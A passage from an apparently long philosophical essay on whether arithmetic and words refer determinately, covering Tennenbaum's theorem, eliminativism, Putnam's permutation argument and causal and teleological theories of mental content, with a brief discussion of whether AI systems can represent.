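None of this affects the apple example, because 2 × 3 = 6 is a theorem and therefore true in every model. Yudkowsky runs into trouble when he appeals to a model that the axioms single out, because the first-order axioms do not single one out.

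In his exchange with Bensinger, he specified second-order logic, which allows statements about all sets of numbers as well as all numbers. By its induction axiom, any set that contains zero and the successor of each of its members contains every number. The set of ordinary numbers meets this condition, so it contains every number, which rules out c.

That argument works only if "any set" covers the set of ordinary numbers. A sceptic can take the axiom to be about a smaller collection of sets that doesn't include it, and non-standard models then satisfy the axioms again. Saying that one means *all* the sets doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that too. A machine can't settle the matter by listing what follows from the second-order axioms on their intended reading. Every arithmetical truth follows from them on that reading, and no machine can list all the arithmetical truths without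 also listing falsehoods.

Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem. Vann McGee suggested that people who learn induction commit themselves to applying it to any vocabulary they might later acquire. Horsten replies in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* that this commitment has the force of the second-order axiom only if some extension of the language could name each set of numbers. Tim Button and Sean Walsh proved within second-order logic that all structures satisfying the axioms have the same form, without first discussing how to interpret the logic. Picollo and Waxman argue in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics* that such a proof may explain how people pick out one structure but is not enough to make arithmetic determinate.

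### Tennenbaum's theorem

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved a theorem that seems to offer a more physical solution. Suppose that someone labels the elements of a countable model with ordinary numbers. Addition in that model is computable if a program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum. Tennenbaum showed that no countable non-standard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition or computable multiplication. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2023) reworks several proofs of the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

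In *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Smith (2014) bases the proof on two sets of numbers that no program can separate. To find such sets, one can number all programs and run each with its own number as the input. The first set contains the numbers of the programs that print 0 and stop, and the second contains the numbers of those that print 1 and stop. The remaining programs do something else. No program can answer "yes" or "no" for every number, with "yes" for all of the first set and "no" for all of the second. If one could, it could be altered to print 1 instead of "yes" and 0 instead of "no", and the original would then give the wrong answer for the altered program's number.

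A non-standard number, however, can store the answers to all these questions at once. The axioms imply that for every n there is a number d such that, for each i below n, the i-th prime divides d if and only if program i prints 0 within n steps. If n is non-standard, d records a result for every ordinary i. The result is correct for all the 0-printers and 1-printers, because each of them stops after an ordinary number of steps.

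If addition in the model were computable, a program could read these entries. To check whether 5 divides d, it would search for an element q such that q + q + q + q + q either equals d or falls short of it by 1, 2, 3 or 4. The axioms guarantee that such a q exists, so the search would end. It could do the same for every prime and so separate the 0-printers from the 1-printers. That is impossible, so addition in the model is not computable.

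In *Computational Structuralism*, Halbach and Horsten (2005) propose that our ability to compute sums helps make arithmetic about the ordinary numbers. In Horsten's later version of the proposal, a child comes to accept some principles of arithmetic, including induction, and masters a method for adding numerals. The principles limit her talk of numbers to models of Peano arithmetic, and the method limits it to models in which addition is computable. Only the standard model meets both conditions. Being able to count would not be enough, because in some non-standard models a program can always find the next number. If Horsten is right, a practical ability that a machine could also have helps determine which model arithmetic is about, which the axioms alone leave open.

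### Whether "computable" assumes the numbers

Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, accept the theorem but deny that it can help anyone worried about non-standard models. Computability requires a procedure that always finishes in finitely many steps, and people who cannot tell standard numbers from non-standard ones cannot tell which numbers of steps are finite.

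Button and Smith compare Tennenbaum's theorem with the much easier theorem that a model of Peano arithmetic is standard if every element has only finitely many elements below it. Nobody would use the easier theorem to explain how we pick out the ordinary numbers, since a person who understands "finitely many" has already picked them out. They think the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem fails for the same reason.

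Halbach and Horsten said that by computability they meant a practical ability to manipulate signs, not the mathematical notion. Button and Smith answer that people's actual abilities extend only to fairly small numbers. The claim that someone can add *any* two numerals is about what she could do with enough time, and "enough time" means any finite number of steps. Their point differs from Saul Kripke's problem about whether a person means addition at all, because here everyone may agree on the answer to every sum.

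In reply, Horsten assumes that we refer to the ordinary numbers and asks how we do it, rather than trying to convince a sceptic that we do. On his account, the child needs only the ability to add, not a concept of finiteness, but her method must in fact end after finitely many steps. If a sceptic reinterprets "finitely many" in this explanation, Horsten answers that the language we already speak is "rock bottom" and that nobody has anything else in which to explain things.

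He is entitled to that distinction, because an account of how words come to refer doesn't have to persuade somebody who doubts that they refer. But it leaves a problem for anyone who hopes that a physical process will determine which model of arithmetic is the intended one. Every real adding machine has limited memory and will eventually break down, so it carries out only finitely many sums, and those have the same results in every model. Only what an ideal machine would do excludes the non-standard models, and we can't describe that machine without mentioning finiteness.

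In a chapter of Boccuni and Sereni's *Objectivity, Realism, and Proof*, Massimiliano Carrara, Matteo Plebani and Enrico Martino conclude that finiteness is a primitive notion that no axioms can capture. They argue that people need it even to understand what a formula is. One might define a string of strokes by saying that a single stroke is a string and that adding a stroke to a string gives another string. A reader who doesn't already understand that every string results from finitely many additions can interpret this definition in non-standard ways. Formulas, proofs and programs are defined the same way.

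This is a strong reply to a sceptic who trusts the theorem-listing machine but doubts that there is a definite series of ordinary numbers, because the numerals the machine prints already form such a series. A more thorough sceptic would have to give up definite formulas and proofs as well. But the reply also means that computation cannot be the source of finiteness. Walter Dean's *Models and Computability* (2014) argues instead that Tennenbaum's theorem suggests that part of our vocabulary for computation is relative to a model. On either view, an appeal to computability is no more secure than an appeal to the ordinary numbers.

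In *How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) showed that the theorem depends on the choice of basic vocabulary by constructing a theory that is equivalent to Peano arithmetic but has a computable non-standard model. The two theories are equivalent in the sense that each can define the other's terms and prove the translations of the other's theorems. In place of addition and multiplication, Pakhomov's theory has one relation, S, among three elements. To recover addition, one first defines a relation that holds between x and y exactly if S(x, y, z) is true for every z. A program can check S for any particular x, y and z, but it can't check infinitely many z's, so addition in this model is still not computable.

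Horsten could reply that children learn to add, not to calculate with S. But then our training in addition, rather than computability in general, excludes the non-standard numbers. Pakhomov also proved that no theory equivalent in this way to the complete set of arithmetical truths has a computable non-standard model, but no machine can list that set.

### Using logic to explain logic

Tennenbaum's theorem assumes classical logic as well as finiteness. *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic* (Maia, 2019) examines the theorem's significance using inconsistent models, in which some sentences are both true and false. Some of these models have only finitely many elements, so a program can add any two elements by looking up the answer in a table. To exclude such models, one has to assume that contradictions are never true.

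A commenter on *Mixed Reference* objected more generally that nobody can reduce logic to anything else, because the reduction would itself require logic. Another commenter agreed that it would require some logic but denied that this undermined the project. Perhaps the laws of physics determine which logical systems are available to the creatures that live under them. For example, creatures in a universe whose laws allowed infinitely long computations might be able to settle questions that we cannot. Showing that physics determines this would require logic, but it would still explain why we have the logic we have.

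That is a good answer if the aim is explanation. Linguists write grammars of English in English, and neuroscientists use their brains to explain how brains work. Justification is harder, because a person who doubts that one may infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A" will not be reassured by an argument that uses the same step, just as further premises did not persuade Carroll's tortoise.

Maddy herself charges Quine with circularity, because he wanted to test logical laws against experience but had to rely on some of them to do so. Sher thinks such a circle can be partial and temporary. People who revise a logical law also rely on mathematics and science, and they can later examine the logical laws they took for granted, while holding other things fixed. Sher doesn't claim that this gives a final justification, but it does allow people to find and correct mistakes in their logic.

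An explanation of logic can also be circular if the facts it relies on already include logical structure. Merely using logic to reason about those facts doesn't make it circular. Maddy avoids this circularity by not trying to derive the structure of ordinary objects from something with no logical structure. She only uses that structure to explain why people reason as they do and why their reasoning works. The theorem-listing machine explains which sentences follow from Peano's axioms, but only because its proofs are finite and each line either follows from earlier ones by a rule or does not. Yudkowsky's computable process therefore doesn't produce logic from something without it, but an eliminativist who accepts that the process is computable has already accepted some logical structure.

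## Arguments that nothing refers to anything

Someone could accept all the rules that govern how an adding machine's wheels turn and still doubt that the wheels stand for numbers. The same doubt can extend to every word and thought. Some philosophers reach it through neuroscience, because they think the best account of the brain does not include content. Others reach it through the theory of meaning, because they find nothing that determines which things our words refer to.

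### Belief as part of a failed theory

People explain each other's actions by what they believe and want. If Ann wants coffee and believes the café on the corner is the best place to get it, she will tend to go there. Philosophers call this way of explaining behaviour folk psychology. They call a state such as believing that it is raining a propositional attitude, because it combines an attitude (believing) with a proposition (that it is raining). In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory like any other, and probably false. He expected neuroscience to replace it without finding anything in the brain that matches beliefs and desires.

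Churchland complained that folk psychology offers almost nothing on why people dream, how they learn or what goes wrong in mental illness, and that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks. Other folk theories, about physics, biology and disease, turned out to be radically mistaken, and the mind is a harder subject than any of those. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that a theory can be incomplete without being false, and that folk psychology has led to fruitful research in scientific psychology.

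Another weakness of the comparison with other folk theories is that people can be badly wrong about something that exists. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, gives the example of lightning. The ancient Greeks had a radically mistaken theory of it, but meteorologists did not conclude that lightning doesn't exist.

Churchland's view of beliefs doesn't imply that nothing represents anything. In later work he described the brain as representing the world through patterns of activity across many neurons, and these patterns are nothing like sentences. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, points out that someone who denies mental content could still accept that a community's public language has content. He contrasts this local denial with "global content eliminativism", the view that nothing is about anything.

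### What happens in a rat's brain

Alexander Rosenberg defends the view that nothing refers to anything. In *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022), he concedes that folk psychology has never had a rival for predicting what a few people nearby will do in the next few minutes, but he thinks research on memory and navigation now supplies one.

The research goes back to a patient known as HM, who lost the ability to form many kinds of new belief after surgeons removed his hippocampus in the 1950s. John O'Keefe later found "place cells" in the hippocampus of rats, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. May-Britt and Edvard Moser found "grid cells" in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, where other cells respond to the animal's direction and speed. The place cells combine these signals. All the cells fire the same sort of electrical pulse, so the signals differ only in which cells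 fire, in what order and how strongly. Rosenberg reports that a researcher can tell from these differences where the rat is and where it is heading.

Long-term storage is similar: the prefrontal cortex holds the same firing sequences, compressed about a hundredfold in time and sometimes reversed. When they return to the hippocampus, they expand again and combine with activity in the nucleus accumbens, which stores the effects of past reward and punishment. This combined activity determines which path the rat takes. Rosenberg says a researcher can predict the choice from the firing alone, without knowing the rat's history or asking what it believes. Human brains have the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so he concludes they contain no states with content either.

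Neuroscientists constantly use the word "representation". Rosenberg responds by citing the philosopher Nicholas Shea's analysis of their usage. Roughly, Shea counts an inner state as a representation if it correlates with, or shares a structure with, something outside the animal, and this relation helps explain why the animal reliably succeeds at some task. Rosenberg accepts this as an account of what neuroscientists mean, but denies that such states are about anything. Shea's account sets aside consciousness, justification, giving reasons to other people and sentence-like structure, and Rosenberg takes this as a tacit admission by neuroscientists that their theories of representation provide no foundation for folk psychology.

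But a state can represent something without any of those four features, as long as it stands for something and can be inaccurate. Suppose the cells that normally fire when a rat is at the north end of a maze fire while it is at the south end, and the rat turns the wrong way. It is natural to call this an error about where the rat is. Rosenberg would give a complete causal explanation that mentions only the firing and the wrong turn, but that wouldn't show that the cells represent nothing. A complete description of the atoms in a tank of helium need not mention temperature either, and the helium still has one. His evidence counts against sentence-like beliefs in the rat, and perhaps in people, but much less against representation in general.

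Many people would object that they can simply tell that their thoughts are about things. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who defend a version of this view, use the string "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". It sounds like noise until one learns that "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". Then one hears that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs, and Horgan and Tienson think the experience has gained content. Rosenberg replies that only the accompanying mental images, or other inner items, have changed. He also asks how a feeling could, by itself, be about something outside it. Both accounts predict that the second hearing will feel different, so the experience doesn't favor either one.

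### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Veit traces the global denial to W.V.O. Quine, who reached it by thinking about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist would naturally translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't decide between the two translations, because the linguist would first have to translate the word for "same". A rival translator could take that word to mean "belongs to the same animal as", and the speakers' answers would then fit "undetached rabbit part" too.

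Quine concluded that translators could write incompatible manuals for the same language that each fit everything its speakers were disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one manual correct. He thought this applied equally to one's neighbours and to oneself. He was willing to talk about beliefs and meanings in daily life, but left them out of his strictest description of reality.

### Shuffling the objects

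Quine's conclusion depends on the claim that a rival translator could always make compensating changes. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), centres on a mathematical proof.

An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. A permutation, π, is a rule that sends each object to an object, never sends two to the same one, and reaches them all. Given an interpretation I and a permutation π, one can define a new interpretation J:

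J(name) = π(I(name))

J(predicate) = the set of every π(x) for which x is in I(predicate)

Words for relations shift in the same way. If "is north of" applies to x and y, in that order, under I, then it applies to π(x) and π(y) under J.

Suppose a world contains only three objects, Paris, Rome and Mount Everest, and a language has the predicates "is a city" and "is in France". Suppose also that π maps Paris to Rome, Rome to Everest and Everest to Paris.

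| Expression | Usual interpretation | After the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | Paris |
| "is a city" | Paris and Rome | Rome and Everest |
| "is in France" | Paris | Rome |

"Paris is in France" was true because Paris was in the set for "is in France". It is still true because "Paris" now names Rome, and Rome is in the new set. "Everest is a city" is still false because "Everest" now names Paris, which is not in the new set for "is a city". "Some city is not in France" was true because of Rome and is now true because of Everest.

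This works for any number of objects. An object x is in a predicate's old set exactly when π(x) is in its new set, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, as does every sentence built from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not". "Something is F" and "everything is F" also keep their truth values, because the new set for F is empty exactly when the old set is, and contains every object exactly when the old set does. The same reasoning, applied one step at a time, covers sentences with several quantifiers. Three objects allow five reinterpretations besides the usual one, and ten objects allow 3,628,799.

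One might suspect that the two interpretations agree only because of how things happen to be, and that they would come apart if, say, Rome were in France. Putnam had an answer to this. He took the sentence "a cat is on a mat" and defined two new words, "cat*" and "mat*", by cases:

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees.
- If some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats.
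- Otherwise, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks.

No cherry is ever on a quark, so "a cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same possible situations as "a cat is on a mat". Even if people agreed about which imaginable situations would make the sentence true, their agreement would not settle whether "cat" refers to cats or to cats*.

According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam thought the conclusion that reference is indeterminate was absurd and blamed it on metaphysical realism. This is the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a mind-independent world. *External Reference and Residual Magic* argues that Putnam should have gone further and given up any substantive relation of reference, including the causal one he had proposed himself.

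Indeterminate reference is a weaker conclusion than the absence of all content. Each sentence has the same truth value under every shuffled interpretation, so "Paris is in France" can still be accurate or inaccurate even if nothing settles which object "Paris" picks out. The argument threatens the reference of words but not the truth conditions of sentences. Rosenberg also denies that sentences have truth conditions, so he cannot get his conclusion from Putnam's theorem.

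### Causation and "just more theory"

The obvious way to rule out the shuffled interpretations is to say that a word refers to something that causes people to use it. People who lived in Paris called it "Paris", others learned the name from them, and our use of the name traces back to that city, not to Rome.

Putnam replied that a permutation reinterprets the word "causes" along with all the others. "Paris causes people to say 'Paris'" remains true under the new interpretation because "causes" stands for a different relation. He called the causal constraint "just more theory", as open to reinterpretation as the rest.

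David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), objected that this misunderstands the constraint. Causal theorists hold that a correct interpretation must connect words with their actual causes, not just make a sentence about causation true. An interpretation that assigns Rome to "Paris" fails to do so, whatever anyone means by "causes". Similarly, the needle of a car's fuel gauge would still depend on the fuel in its tank even if someone reinterpreted every sentence in the car's manual.

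Putnam could still ask why causation, rather than some shuffled counterpart of it, makes words refer, and he would call it magic to answer that it just does. Some of his defenders take the argument as a challenge to give an account of causation that is both informative and believable. Lewis's objection doesn't meet that challenge, but it shows that the theorem alone doesn't settle whether words refer to particular things, because the theorem concerns only the truth of sentences and reference may depend on something else. A causal theorist still has to say which of a word's many causes it refers to, since light waves and nerve signals also help cause people to say "Paris".

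Others think that even behaviour rules out most permutations. Donald Davidson claimed that if one theory of truth for a language fits all the evidence, so does any theory that a permutation generates from it. Henry Jackman answers that such theories are parts of larger theories of people's behaviour, which makes the indeterminacy much less widespread. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) argues that speakers' utterances depend on their situation, and some depend on particular parts of it, so only rather exceptional reinterpretations are compatible with these facts.

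Lewis's own solution relied on the idea that some properties are more natural than others. "Green" marks a real similarity between things, unlike Goodman's "grue". Lewis held that the correct interpretation, among those that fit what people say, is the one that assigns the most natural properties overall. He called more natural properties more eligible to be meant. Being a cat is far more eligible than being a cat*, which means being a cat in some situations and a cherry in others. This constraint doesn't require speakers to have a theory of naturalness, just as a causal constraint doesn't require them to have a theory of causes.

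The proposal assumes that the world has joints of the kind Sider defends, so someone who rejects those joints can't use it. Also, in a universe with two exactly similar halves, a permutation that swapped each object with its twin would leave every natural property with the same members, so eligibility could not settle which of two twin cities "Paris" named. Causation could settle it if the speaker had dealt with only one of the cities.

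### The charge of self-refutation

A person who says that nothing refers seems to rely on words that do refer. C.D. Broad raised a similar objection in 1925 to the denial that there are mental states. He argued that anyone who denies this must think that other people misjudge the matter, and a misjudgement is a mental state.

Churchland's 1981 article parodies this objection. In the parody, a defender of the old belief that living things contain a vital spirit argues that a critic who denies this must have no vital spirit, so he is dead and the noises he makes are meaningless. The defender is assuming the theory in dispute. Someone who asks an eliminativist "do you believe that there are no beliefs?" similarly assumes that accepting a claim consists in having a belief. But biologists can explain what it is to be alive without appealing to vital spirit, and eliminativists likewise need an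 account of what it is to assert something without appealing to belief.

Parent offers, on the eliminativist's behalf, an account of affirmation that does not require content. On this account, a speaker affirms a sentence if she is disposed to utter it in the conditions that explain why people keep using it. He compares this with a computer that produces a string of symbols and so makes it available for further processing.

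Paul Boghossian raised an objection in 1990 that is harder to answer. He took having content to mean having truth conditions, so the global eliminativist must say that every sentence of the form "S has a truth condition" is false. But a sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition that is not met. The eliminativist can avoid this contradiction by adopting a deflationary view of truth, on which "'snow is white' is true" is merely another way of asserting that snow is white. Calling the sentence false is then merely another way of asserting that snow is not white, which doesn't imply that the sentence has a truth condition.

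Boghossian also argues that this escape removes the eliminativist's reason for being one. She denied that beliefs exist because she thought that neuroscience, unlike folk psychology, describes what really happens in the brain. But if truth is only a device for repeating sentences, "this joke is funny" can be true in the same sense as any sentence in a neuroscience textbook, and she can no longer claim that neuroscience corresponds to reality in some stronger way.

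Rosenberg replies that nobody understands truth well enough to prove the charge against him. Philosophers have spent a century on sentences such as "this sentence is false" without agreeing on what property "true" names, or whether it names one. He recognises that this alone doesn't entitle him to prefer neuroscience. So he gives the name "eurt" to whatever property explains why some theories predict well and keep improving, and "eslaf" to whatever property explains why others don't. Scientists and philosophers can then look for these properties. He uses Brian Skyrms's mathematical models to account for communication. In these models, creatures as simple as microorganisms begin by affecting each other at random. They come to coordinate through signals, without needing to understand anything, because selection or reinforcement favours the signals that work.

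The most obvious reason a theory predicts well, though, is that it describes the world more or less correctly. Rosenberg says he would gladly accept a coherent account of truth as an account of eurt, but if that account involved correspondence, it would reintroduce content. He also doubts that "true" picks out a real property, and picking out is a kind of reference, so he needs a substitute for that notion as well. His reply shows that his opponents haven't proved a contradiction, but he has yet to supply the theory of language his view requires.

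### A fiction or a method

Parent mainly proposes that eliminativists treat talk of beliefs as a kind of fiction. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is harmless if it is short for "according to folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit". Similarly, where talk of beliefs is too useful to give up, "Ann believes that the café is open" could mean only that this sentence follows from a chosen list of folk-psychological statements together with other facts. A computer program could in principle check whether it does. A sentence about a chemical at a synapse has no implied prefix of this kind, so the eliminativist can distinguish neuroscience from folk psychology using only the thin notion of truth.

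Parent acknowledges that his eliminativist can affirm the sentences of neuroscience but cannot add that they are true in any stronger sense. The same limit applies to the eliminativist's claim that there are no beliefs. This position is consistent, but it is weaker than the one Boghossian's opponents wanted, since they took neuroscience to have revealed what really exists. Parent is undecided about whether folk psychology is a fiction.

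Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, thinks philosophers have misdescribed eliminativism from the start. William Ramsey defines it as the claim that certain mental things do not exist. Tümkaya argues that Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich were chiefly proposing a method for revising, replacing or abandoning psychological concepts in response to science. In his view, any conclusion about what exists comes later and depends on how the science turns out. He reads Churchland's article as a bet on the future of neuroscience, and the earlier authors as trying to show that people could intelligibly give up folk psychology altogether.

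If Tümkaya is right, the charge of self-refutation doesn't apply to these authors, because recommending a method for revising concepts isn't asserting that no assertion has content. But his reading doesn't help Rosenberg, who does deny that anything has content. It also removes the threat to machine representation, at least for now, because a policy of waiting for science doesn't imply that any particular system lacks content.

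### People and machines

Boghossian observed that the best arguments against mental content apply equally to content anywhere else it is supposed to occur, including in sentences. They therefore apply equally to brains and computers. If one of them succeeded, Bensinger's "AIs cannot represent, period" would follow, but so would the conclusion that people cannot represent. Such an argument cannot by itself show that AI systems lack something humans have.

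Rosenberg explains a rat's choice by the order and strength of its neurons' firing, and an engineer can explain a neural network's output by its weights and activations. If the engineer's explanation shows that the network's states are about nothing, Rosenberg's shows the same about the rat's, and a similar explanation of human behaviour would show it about ours. If people's states can have content even when their behaviour has a full causal explanation, so can a machine's. Putnam's permutations likewise apply to the sentence "Paris is in France" whether a geographer or a chatbot produces it.

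This parity doesn't show that machines represent anything. Someone who thinks only people can represent things can accept the parity and still point to a relevant difference between people and machines. Veit describes philosophers who think original intentionality comes from the shared practices of a linguistic community, which excludes animals and robots that belong to no such community. Others appeal to consciousness. At the opposite extreme, Daniel Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs if ascribing them reliably predicts its behaviour, which seems to imply that a mousetrap believes a mouse is within reach.

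According to the causal reply to Putnam, "Paris" refers to Paris because of people's dealings with it. If so, a person who has lived there and a program that has only processed text may be related to the city differently, even if they produce the same sentences about it.

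## Causal theories of what a state represents

The causal reply to Putnam left open which of a word's many causes the word refers to. A causal theory of content has to identify what a state represents among everything that produces or accompanies it. The theory can't rely on meanings or intentions, because it is supposed to explain them. It also has to allow for states that misrepresent things.

Philosophers usually test these theories on the example of a frog catching flies. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond to small, dark, moving objects. The object is usually a fly, which the frog eats, but a frog will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. The frog seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly, and a theorist has to explain what makes this a mistake or deny that it is one.

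### Ninety flies and ten pellets

Fred Dretske based his theory, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), on probability. A signal carries the information that a thing s has the property F exactly when

P(s is F | signal, k) = 1

and the probability given k alone is less than 1. Here k is what the receiver already knows. A single cell knows nothing, so for simple representations Dretske relied on stable background conditions instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A local regularity is enough. Where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that somebody is at the door, but it would stop indicating this if squirrels took up the habit.

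Suppose that a cell in a frog's visual system fires 100 times, 90 times for flies and 10 times for pellets. Treating these frequencies as probabilities gives:

P(fly | firing) = 90/100 = 0.9

P(fly or pellet | firing) = 100/100 = 1

The cell's firing carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, but not that there is a fly. If the cell represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "fly or pellet", and its representation was correct all 100 times. If a toy beetle sets it off tomorrow, the content will be "fly or pellet or toy beetle", and the representation will again be correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

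Lowering the required probability to 0.9 would let "fly" pass the test, but "fly or pellet" would still pass by a wider margin. Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. A theorist who looks for the strongest correlation will therefore tend to conclude that the state represents a list of alternatives.

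Dretske first tried to solve the problem by saying that a state gets its content during a learning period. If a frog learned to snap in a pond without pellets, its cell would have indicated flies and nothing else, and any later response to a pellet would be an error. Fodor objected that learning has no principled stopping point. Also, a pellet in the pond would have set off the cell during the learning period, so the frog might equally have learned "fly or pellet". If there is a teacher, one could answer that the teacher meant the pupil to learn about flies, but then the content comes from the teacher's intentions.

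In later work, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of indicating smoke, so functions seem to allow for error. But a state can acquire the function of indicating flies only if it does indicate flies, and on Dretske's strict definition of indication, it must never fire without a fly while it is acquiring that function.

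Dretske himself raised another difficulty. Some ocean bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen contain tiny magnets that steer them toward magnetic north, which takes them down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held near them can lead them up to their death. It is unclear whether their magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is or correctly indicate the local magnetic field, which is how they helped the bacteria in the first place. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing have states that are definitely about that thing. He later dropped this as a condition for having content at all.

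### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to do without functions and learning periods. Suppose that a fox on a dark night makes someone think "dog". The fox has this effect only because dogs cause the same thought. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to recognise foxes in the dark, dogs would go on causing it. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a state means X if three conditions hold:

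- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true.
- This dependence holds at a given time and is not just a matter of history.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean food.

The theory seems to imply that the frog's cell represents "small dark moving thing". Flies and pellets both set off the cell because they are small, dark and moving. If flies became large and white, pellets would still set it off, so the response to pellets doesn't depend on the response to flies. If the content is "small dark moving thing", the frog makes no mistake when it responds to a pellet.

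Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, even if dogs did not trigger it. The state would then have a cause that does not depend on dogs, so the theory would give it no content. The objection is even stronger for neural networks, because an engineer can set any activation to any value by typing a number.

Fodor also has to explain why the dependence holds. The obvious explanation, that foxes cause the thought "dog" because people mistake them for dogs, assumes that the thought is already about dogs. Fodor's conditions may therefore describe states that have content without explaining how they got it.

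### What natural selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander returned to functions, but did not require perfect correlation. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but pumping is its function because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. Roughly, on Neander's definition, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind them. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Likewise, a state can fail to match the condition it is supposed to match.

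Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's cell represents. Millikan asks what had to be true for the systems that use the cell's signal to benefit the frog's ancestors. Snapping helped them when there was food, so the cell represents frog food, and firing at a pellet is an error. Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. Natural selection favoured cells that responded to small dark moving things, so on her view that is what the cell represents. It represents the pellet correctly, even though snapping at it doesn't get the frog a meal. It would misrepresent if damage made it fire at something large and still.

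Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle such questions, because if the small dark things around frogs were nearly always flies, then frogs that caught one also caught the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that being small and dark never nourished a frog. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't refute Neander, because being small and dark did cause the cell to fire. Both properties played a causal part in the frog's evolution, at different stages.

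Paul Pietroski invented a case to show that theories that base content on benefit can assign strange contents. Creatures called kimus like the red of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. On a theory like Millikan's, the kimus' inner state represents the direction free of snorfs, even though no living kimu has ever met a snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red.

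The best-known objection comes from a story by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules form an exact copy of him, which walks to his house and seems to talk philosophy. This Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so none of his states has a function. On Millikan's theory, he has no thoughts about the house he is walking toward. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that Swampman was the most important reason its author's naturalistically minded colleagues gave for rejecting such theories.

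Defenders often reply that they are describing what content actually consists in, as chemists do for water, and that intuitions about imaginary cases are a poor guide to this. But Swampman would behave exactly as Davidson would, so it is unclear what a history of selection adds to an explanation of anyone's behaviour.

### Shea's conditions

Shea combines functions with correlation and tries to show what history explains. He limits his account to states simpler than beliefs and conscious experiences. He begins with what he calls a task function. An output F is a task function of a system S if and only if both of these are true:

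- S produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different external conditions that are relevant to whether it succeeds.
- Producing F has been systematically stabilised, or someone intentionally designed S to produce F.

An output of a system S can be stabilised in any of three ways. Producing the output may have contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of S's kind. Producing it may have contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it. Or, if S is an organism, producing it may have contributed directly to S's survival.

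Shea then asks which correlations help S to perform its task functions. A state R carries exploitable information about a condition C if there is some region throughout which R makes C more probable, or throughout which R makes C less probable, for a single underlying reason:

P(C | R) > P(C), or P(C | R) < P(C)

The probability can be less than 1. R represents C if this correlation plays an unmediated role in explaining how S performs its task functions by running an algorithm that involves R. "Unmediated" means that the explanation doesn't depend on a further correlation between C and something else.

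Shea illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a line. One internal quantity, r, varies with the robot's position, and another, t, comes to store the position of a charger. The robot subtracts r from t and moves in the direction of the difference until the difference is zero. At first t varies at random, but when the robot happens to reach the charger, t stays fixed, and learning has stabilised the robot's habit of going there.

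Suppose the charger is at 10 and the robot is at 4. The difference is 6, so the robot moves right until it reaches 10. If a fault makes r read 2 too high, the difference falls to zero at position 8 and the robot stops short. The error in r explains why the robot fails to recharge. The value of r also correlates with activity in the robot's sensors, but that activity helps explain success only because it correlates with the robot's position, so r represents position rather than sensor activity.

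The firing of the frog's cell correlates with a pattern of light on the retina and with small dark things, but these correlations help the frog only because both also correlate with flies. The correlation between firing and flies explains the frog's success directly, so Shea counts the response to a pellet as an error. He accepts that nothing settles whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and calls it "flyish".

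A match in structure can also give internal states content. Suppose a relation V between the internal states of a system S corresponds to a relation H between things in the world. The match is exploitable if S's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and if H and the things it relates matter to S's task functions. If the match is exploitable and also plays an unmediated role in explaining how S performs those functions, then two states that stand in V represent the corresponding things as standing in H.

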